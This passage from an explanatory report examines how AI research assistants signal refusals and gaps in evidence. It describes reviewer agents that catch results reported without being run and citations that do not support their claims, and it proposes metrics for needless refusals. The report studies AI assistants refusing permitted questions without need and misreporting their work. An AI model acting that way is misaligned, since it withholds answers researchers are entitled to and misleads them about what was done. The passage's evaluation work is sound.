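Google Cloud defines "rejected" to mean that an agent "can't or won't proceed", which merges the two cases a researcher most needs to separate. A developer can separate them without changing the protocol, because each task can also carry a message and custom data. The five elements of a clear refusal could go there as five fields, along with any partial answer. This works only if every agent in the chain reads the fields and passes them on.

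### What current research tools show

Claude Science keeps an unusually full record of its work. According to Anthropic, each version of a file that Claude saves to a project has five tabs, which contain the surrounding conversation, a reproducible script, a log of every command that ran, the software environment and any review findings. If the script and the log disagree, the user should trust the log. Lecoq praised this record, which traces each fact in a review to its source. But a refusal usually isn't a saved file, so it may have no such record unless the researcher asks Claude to save one.

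The workbench also has a reviewer, a second agent that compares Claude's claims with what Claude did. It looks for problems such as a citation that doesn't support its claim, or a result that Claude reported without running anything. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, it runs automatically on the more expensive plans, while Pro users have to turn automatic review on. Anyone can press "Request review". Each finding shows the claim and the evidence, and Claude has to correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply.

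Francis told Mackenzie that early testers had asked for such a button and that it noticeably improved accuracy, but this is one user's impression, not a measurement. The reviewer doesn't repeat analyses or judge whether a method suited the question. Anthropic's examples all concern claims that go too far, not needless refusals. Users can add their own criteria, so a lab could tell the reviewer to check the files for the answer whenever Claude declines to give one.

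Biomni, a biomedical agent from the company Phylo, offers a similar check. Phylo's *Scientific Review* describes a second agent that examines a finished response when the user asks. It looks for unsupported claims and missing limitations, so it might notice that all the mice were young. Both products check the reply after the first agent has written it, so a researcher who skips the review or reads too quickly may act on the error first.

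Asta puts more emphasis on organising the literature. Its "Summarize Literature" tool was formerly called Ai2 Scholar QA (Price, 2025, *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) Announces Launch of Asta*). *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025) describes how Scholar QA searches more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full-text papers, groups the passages it finds, and writes a report with expandable sections. This layout would suit a partial answer, with one section for young mice and another stating that the search found nothing on old ones. Since the index had far more abstracts than full papers, a report should also state whether the assistant had read abstracts or full papers.

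In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) examine how many references Asta cites and how consistent they are. They note that there is little evidence on the stability and biases of such citation systems. If a tool cites different papers each time it gets the same question, its report of one search is a poor guide to which papers exist.

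Ai2 acknowledges how much its tools depend on context from researchers. *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (Ai2, 2026) describes work with cancer researchers on AutoDiscovery, a tool that proposes hypotheses from data. Some were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense until experts added what they knew. If an assistant declines to answer and asks for such knowledge, a clear place to add it in the interface would make the refusal easier to act on.

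Elicit comes closest to a confidence flag with a defined scale, and it shows supporting quotes from the paper beside its answers. Based on its own testing, Elicit claims that its high-accuracy columns have half the error rate of its regular ones. Causaly claims to do the most for search coverage. It says its system searches in passes, records where evidence is strong or thin, and stops when it has covered the necessary areas. In an internal test on five biomedical questions, Causaly's experts scored 643 documents by hand and reported that its system found 85% of the primary sources needed, while two general-purpose AI systems found 60% and 45%. This is weak evidence because the test used only five questions, all chosen by the seller. The test also didn't measure whether the system stopped at the right time or labelled thin evidence correctly.

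Outsiders can't easily check such claims. *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* describes most tools in this field, including Elicit and Consensus, as closed source and expensive to use. It is therefore hard to compare how Consensus, another AI tool for searching research papers, and Asta decide that evidence is weak. Researchers can still compare the products' responses by giving each the same question with a known gap in the evidence.

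### Measuring whether a design works

A developer needs measures that show whether a refusal helped the researcher as well as whether it was justified. Researchers have tried some of these:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Tried so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals resolved by context | Supply the item that the refusal names, ask again and count correct answers | Apparently not for scientific assistants |
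| Correct reasons | Create a known gap and check whether the refusal identifies it | Yes, by Muhamed and colleagues, on general-knowledge questions |
| Needless and missed refusals | Ask questions with and without the passage that answers them | Yes, by Wen and colleagues, partly on scientific questions |
| Search recall | Compare the papers found with a list that experts compiled | Yes, by Causaly, on five questions |
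| The researcher's next step | Show researchers a refusal and ask what they would do | Apparently not |
| Errors found through flags | Record which flags readers open and which errors they find | Partly, since Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on sources |
| Refusals that survive a handover | Plant refusals in a chain of agents and count how many reach the final report | Apparently not |

The share of refusals resolved by context is probably the most useful addition. Baidya defines a similar "resolution rate", the number of known items divided by the number the question requires. If three of four items are known, the rate is 0.75, and it rises to 1 when the user supplies the fourth. But Baidya reports no results for it, and a system could have every item and still give a wrong answer.

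Counting correct answers would avoid that problem. Suppose an assistant declines 40 questions, and a researcher can supply the item it named for 25 of them. If the assistant then answers 18 of those 25 correctly, the share resolved is 72%. The other 15 don't count because the researcher couldn't supply the item.

Some of those 18 refusals may have been unnecessary. The developer can check this with the earlier control, which supplies an unrelated paper in place of the missing item. If the assistant still answers five of the 18 questions correctly, the share resolved by adding the missing context falls to 13 out of 25, or 52%.

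A high share can also be a bad sign. The assistant is right to ask a researcher for unpublished data from their own lab, but it should find open-access papers itself. If most of the missing items were open-access papers, the developer would do better to improve the search than the wording of the refusal.
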